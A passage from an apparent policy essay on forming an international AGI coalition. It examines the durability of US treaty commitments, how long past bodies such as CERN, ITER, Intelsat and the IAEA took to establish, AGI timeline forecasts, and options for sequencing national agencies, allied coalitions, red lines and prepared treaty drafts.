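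International commitments have been just as fragile. President Obama treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a nonbinding political commitment, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. Obama also joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. The United States left it in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

Approval by Congress offers some protection against withdrawal, but not much. The 1948 law that authorised American membership of the World Health Organization requires one year's notice before the country leaves. Trump gave notice in 2020, but Biden took office and cancelled it before the notice period ended. Trump gave notice again in 2025, with no presidential election due within the year, and the United States left a year later.

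Even a treaty may not last. In January 2026 Trump ordered officials to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list includes the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992. In Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), the law professor Jean Galbraith points out that the order did not immediately end membership, because the convention requires a year's notice. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president acting alone can withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty, as the International Bar Association's *Trump administration withdraws from dozens of international organisations in unprecedented move* notes. Since the mid-twentieth century, presidents have usually withdrawn from treaties on their own.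 In a 2020 opinion that guides officials but does not bind the courts, the Justice Department claimed that Congress could not even require a president to announce a withdrawal in advance.

Julian Nyarko compared thousands of American agreements in a 2019 article and found that treaties lasted longer on average than executive agreements. Some of that difference may exist because the agreements presidents send to the Senate already have wide support. Still, a foreign government could reasonably take a two-thirds Senate vote as a sign that the next president would also want to stay in the treaty.

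Negotiators could write a long notice period for withdrawal into the agreement. A period of slightly more than four years would always extend past the next presidential inauguration, so the president inaugurated then could cancel the withdrawal. However, a president who believed AGI was a year away might ignore the notice period.

### How long earlier coalitions took

This table shows time in years from the first serious proposal for each of four international bodies. "Main work" means the first accelerator at CERN, the start of research at ITER, satellite service at Intelsat, and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

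| Body | Start of the count | Years to signature | Years to legal existence | Years to main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Louis de Broglie's proposal for a European laboratory, December 1949 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| ITER | Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal to Ronald Reagan, November 1985 | 21.0 | 21.9 | About 48 (planned) |
| Intelsat | President Kennedy's invitation to other countries, July 1961 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
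| IAEA | President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations, December 1953 | 2.9 | 3.6 | About 8.5 |

The length of time depends on the starting point. The IAEA took 11 years to create if the count begins with the Baruch Plan in June 1946. The table also leaves out failed proposals, which makes the typical proposal's outcome look better than it is.

For these four bodies, approval after signature took at most about a quarter of the total time needed to come into legal existence. Intelsat avoided this delay because its interim agreement took effect on the day it opened for signature and the United States joined without a Senate vote. A quicker legal route would therefore save an AGI coalition months rather than years, unless it also made the bargaining easier. It might, because Putnam's theory implies that negotiators spend some of the time before signature finding terms that legislatures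 will accept.

The process of creating an AGI coalition has arguably not begun. Researchers have published designs for one since 2023, but no American president has proposed a joint AGI project to other governments the way Kennedy proposed a joint satellite system.

### Will AGI arrive first?

A common argument is that AGI will arrive before any coalition can be built. It depends on four premises:

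1. AGI will arrive by a certain date, whatever governments do in the meantime.
2. Governments will not make a serious proposal before a certain date.
3. From then on, a coalition will need about as long as similar ones did.
4. A coalition that starts work after AGI arrives will be of no use.

The conclusion follows if AGI would arrive before building is finished, counting from the date of the proposal. Forecasts of AGI differ so much that the argument can succeed or fail depending on which forecast a government believes.

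In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. This milestone concerns only AI research, so a system could reach it without being able to do all other cognitive work. Clark can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but his company also benefits when investors expect rapid progress.

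*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives a much longer timeline. It defines AGI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

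If a president proposed a coalition in January 2027 and it moved at Intelsat's pace, members would sign in early 2030 and the coalition would start work by the end of that year. At CERN's pace, the coalition's first equipment would be running in late 2034. At ITER's pace, members would not sign until 2048. All of these dates are too late if Clark's milestone arrives by the end of 2028, but if AGI arrives in 2050, only a coalition as slow as ITER would not be ready in time.

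The date of the proposal becomes critical if AGI arrives in the early 2030s. If serious talks have to wait for a new American president in January 2029, even a coalition set up as quickly as Intelsat would not be working until the end of 2032.

Governments could delay AGI through licensing laws or limits on training runs, so the claim that they cannot affect its arrival date is weak. A national law can take effect without a coalition. But the delay would have to cover every country close to the frontier, so a long one would probably also need China's agreement.

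A coalition formed late would probably still be useful. The IAEA was founded 12 years after the first atomic bomb and still helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A late coalition is more likely to be useless if the first country with AGI could quickly gain an advantage that no rival could reverse, because that country would then have little reason to accept limits or share control.

#### Institutions built in a crisis

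Supporters of a coalition reply that governments move much faster when they are frightened. Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, called for a western alliance in January 1948, as fear of the Soviet Union grew. Twelve states signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. The US Senate approved it by 82 votes to 13 in July, and it took effect in August, 19 months after Bevin's speech. During the euro crisis, governments agreed on a rescue fund in May 2010, set it up as a company the next month, and used it to lend money to Ireland early in 2011.

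These cases make the third premise much less convincing for agreements among allies. At NATO's pace, a coalition proposed in January 2027 would have a treaty in force by August 2028, just before Clark's later date. But signing a treaty is easier than building something new. NATO's joint military command did not begin work until April 1951, more than three years after Bevin's speech, even though its members already had armies. An AGI coalition would have to obtain chips, power and secure buildings.

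Quick agreements between rivals are rarer. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished the test-ban treaty in less than two weeks of talks. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 that September. The crisis helped the three governments finish an agreement, but they had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and already knew where they disagreed.

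Delay could also make a joint project more expensive. Forethought estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. A joint project with a training run several times larger would then need a sum that few legislatures would consider.

### Which step should come first?

#### A national agency

Hausenloy and colleagues would start with bans in a few leading countries, which could then lead to a treaty. A national regulator would help by giving a government the legal power to enforce an international limit at home. Inspectors and allies would also know which office to deal with. But the regulator's supporters would first have to overcome the industry's opposition and the fear that China would gain while American companies waited for licences.

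A national agency that builds AGI would ease the obstacle of private ownership, because the government would have its own model to share. But it would also make a coalition harder to agree on. China would have more reason to race, and officials who controlled the leading system would have less reason to share that control with allies, as Britain found in 1946 with the atomic bomb. A country that intends to build first and share later should therefore require sharing in the agency's founding law.

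#### A small coalition

Starting with a few democracies, as Forethought suggests, would reduce the number of governments that can delay a deal. If each founder had a 95% chance of ratifying a treaty, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify it would be about 86% with three founders but only 63% with nine. Negotiators can reduce this risk by letting a treaty take effect before every signatory has ratified it. CERN's convention needed only seven ratifications to take effect, provided those states supplied at least 75% of the budget.

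Forethought expects a coalition to limit any one country's power more than an American government project would. By combining resources, the coalition might also gain a large enough lead to pause during dangerous stages of development. But China would probably see it as a rival project, so starting with a coalition of allies makes bargaining among them easier but worsens the conflict between the United States and China.

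Forethought thinks American leaders would be more likely to join the coalition if they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. But it thinks they will more probably see AI as a major invention like electricity. In that case, sharing costs would be a more persuasive reason to join, though American companies' ability to raise money weakens this reason.

#### Red lines and inspections

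Some campaigners want governments to ban the most dangerous AI systems and uses before they discuss a joint laboratory. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. By early December 2026 they had not done so.

This order largely avoids two obstacles, because companies would keep their models and governments would pay for inspectors instead of chips. Rivals would also not have to share a laboratory. But global bans would need China's consent from the start, and governments would have to bargain over intrusive inspections first instead of last. Countries that mainly fear depending on American AI would also gain less, because a ban would not give them access to better models.

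Supporters of starting with a general agreement point to the ozone treaties. In 1985, governments signed a general convention with no limits on particular chemicals. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set limits that they tightened over time. With nuclear controls, governments created the inspection agency first. The IAEA had existed for more than a decade when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and gave it a much larger inspection role. Governments could therefore start an AI inspection body with voluntary visits while they negotiated binding limits.

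#### Drafts ready for a crisis

Forethought has published a draft treaty in plain English in case political opinion changes suddenly. Officials could also prepare implementing laws, budgets and inspection procedures without a vote in Congress or an agreement with China. This would save time after a focusing event, as earlier talks did for the 1963 test-ban treaty. Preparation would not remove a veto player, and fast-changing details such as computing thresholds would need regular revision.

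The main danger is that frightened legislators would approve a prepared text without examining it. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and gave the government broad surveillance powers, including some that officials had sought for years. A draft that concentrated control of AGI could pass just as quickly. Legislators and outside experts should therefore debate these drafts publicly before a crisis, even though this would give opponents more time to organise.
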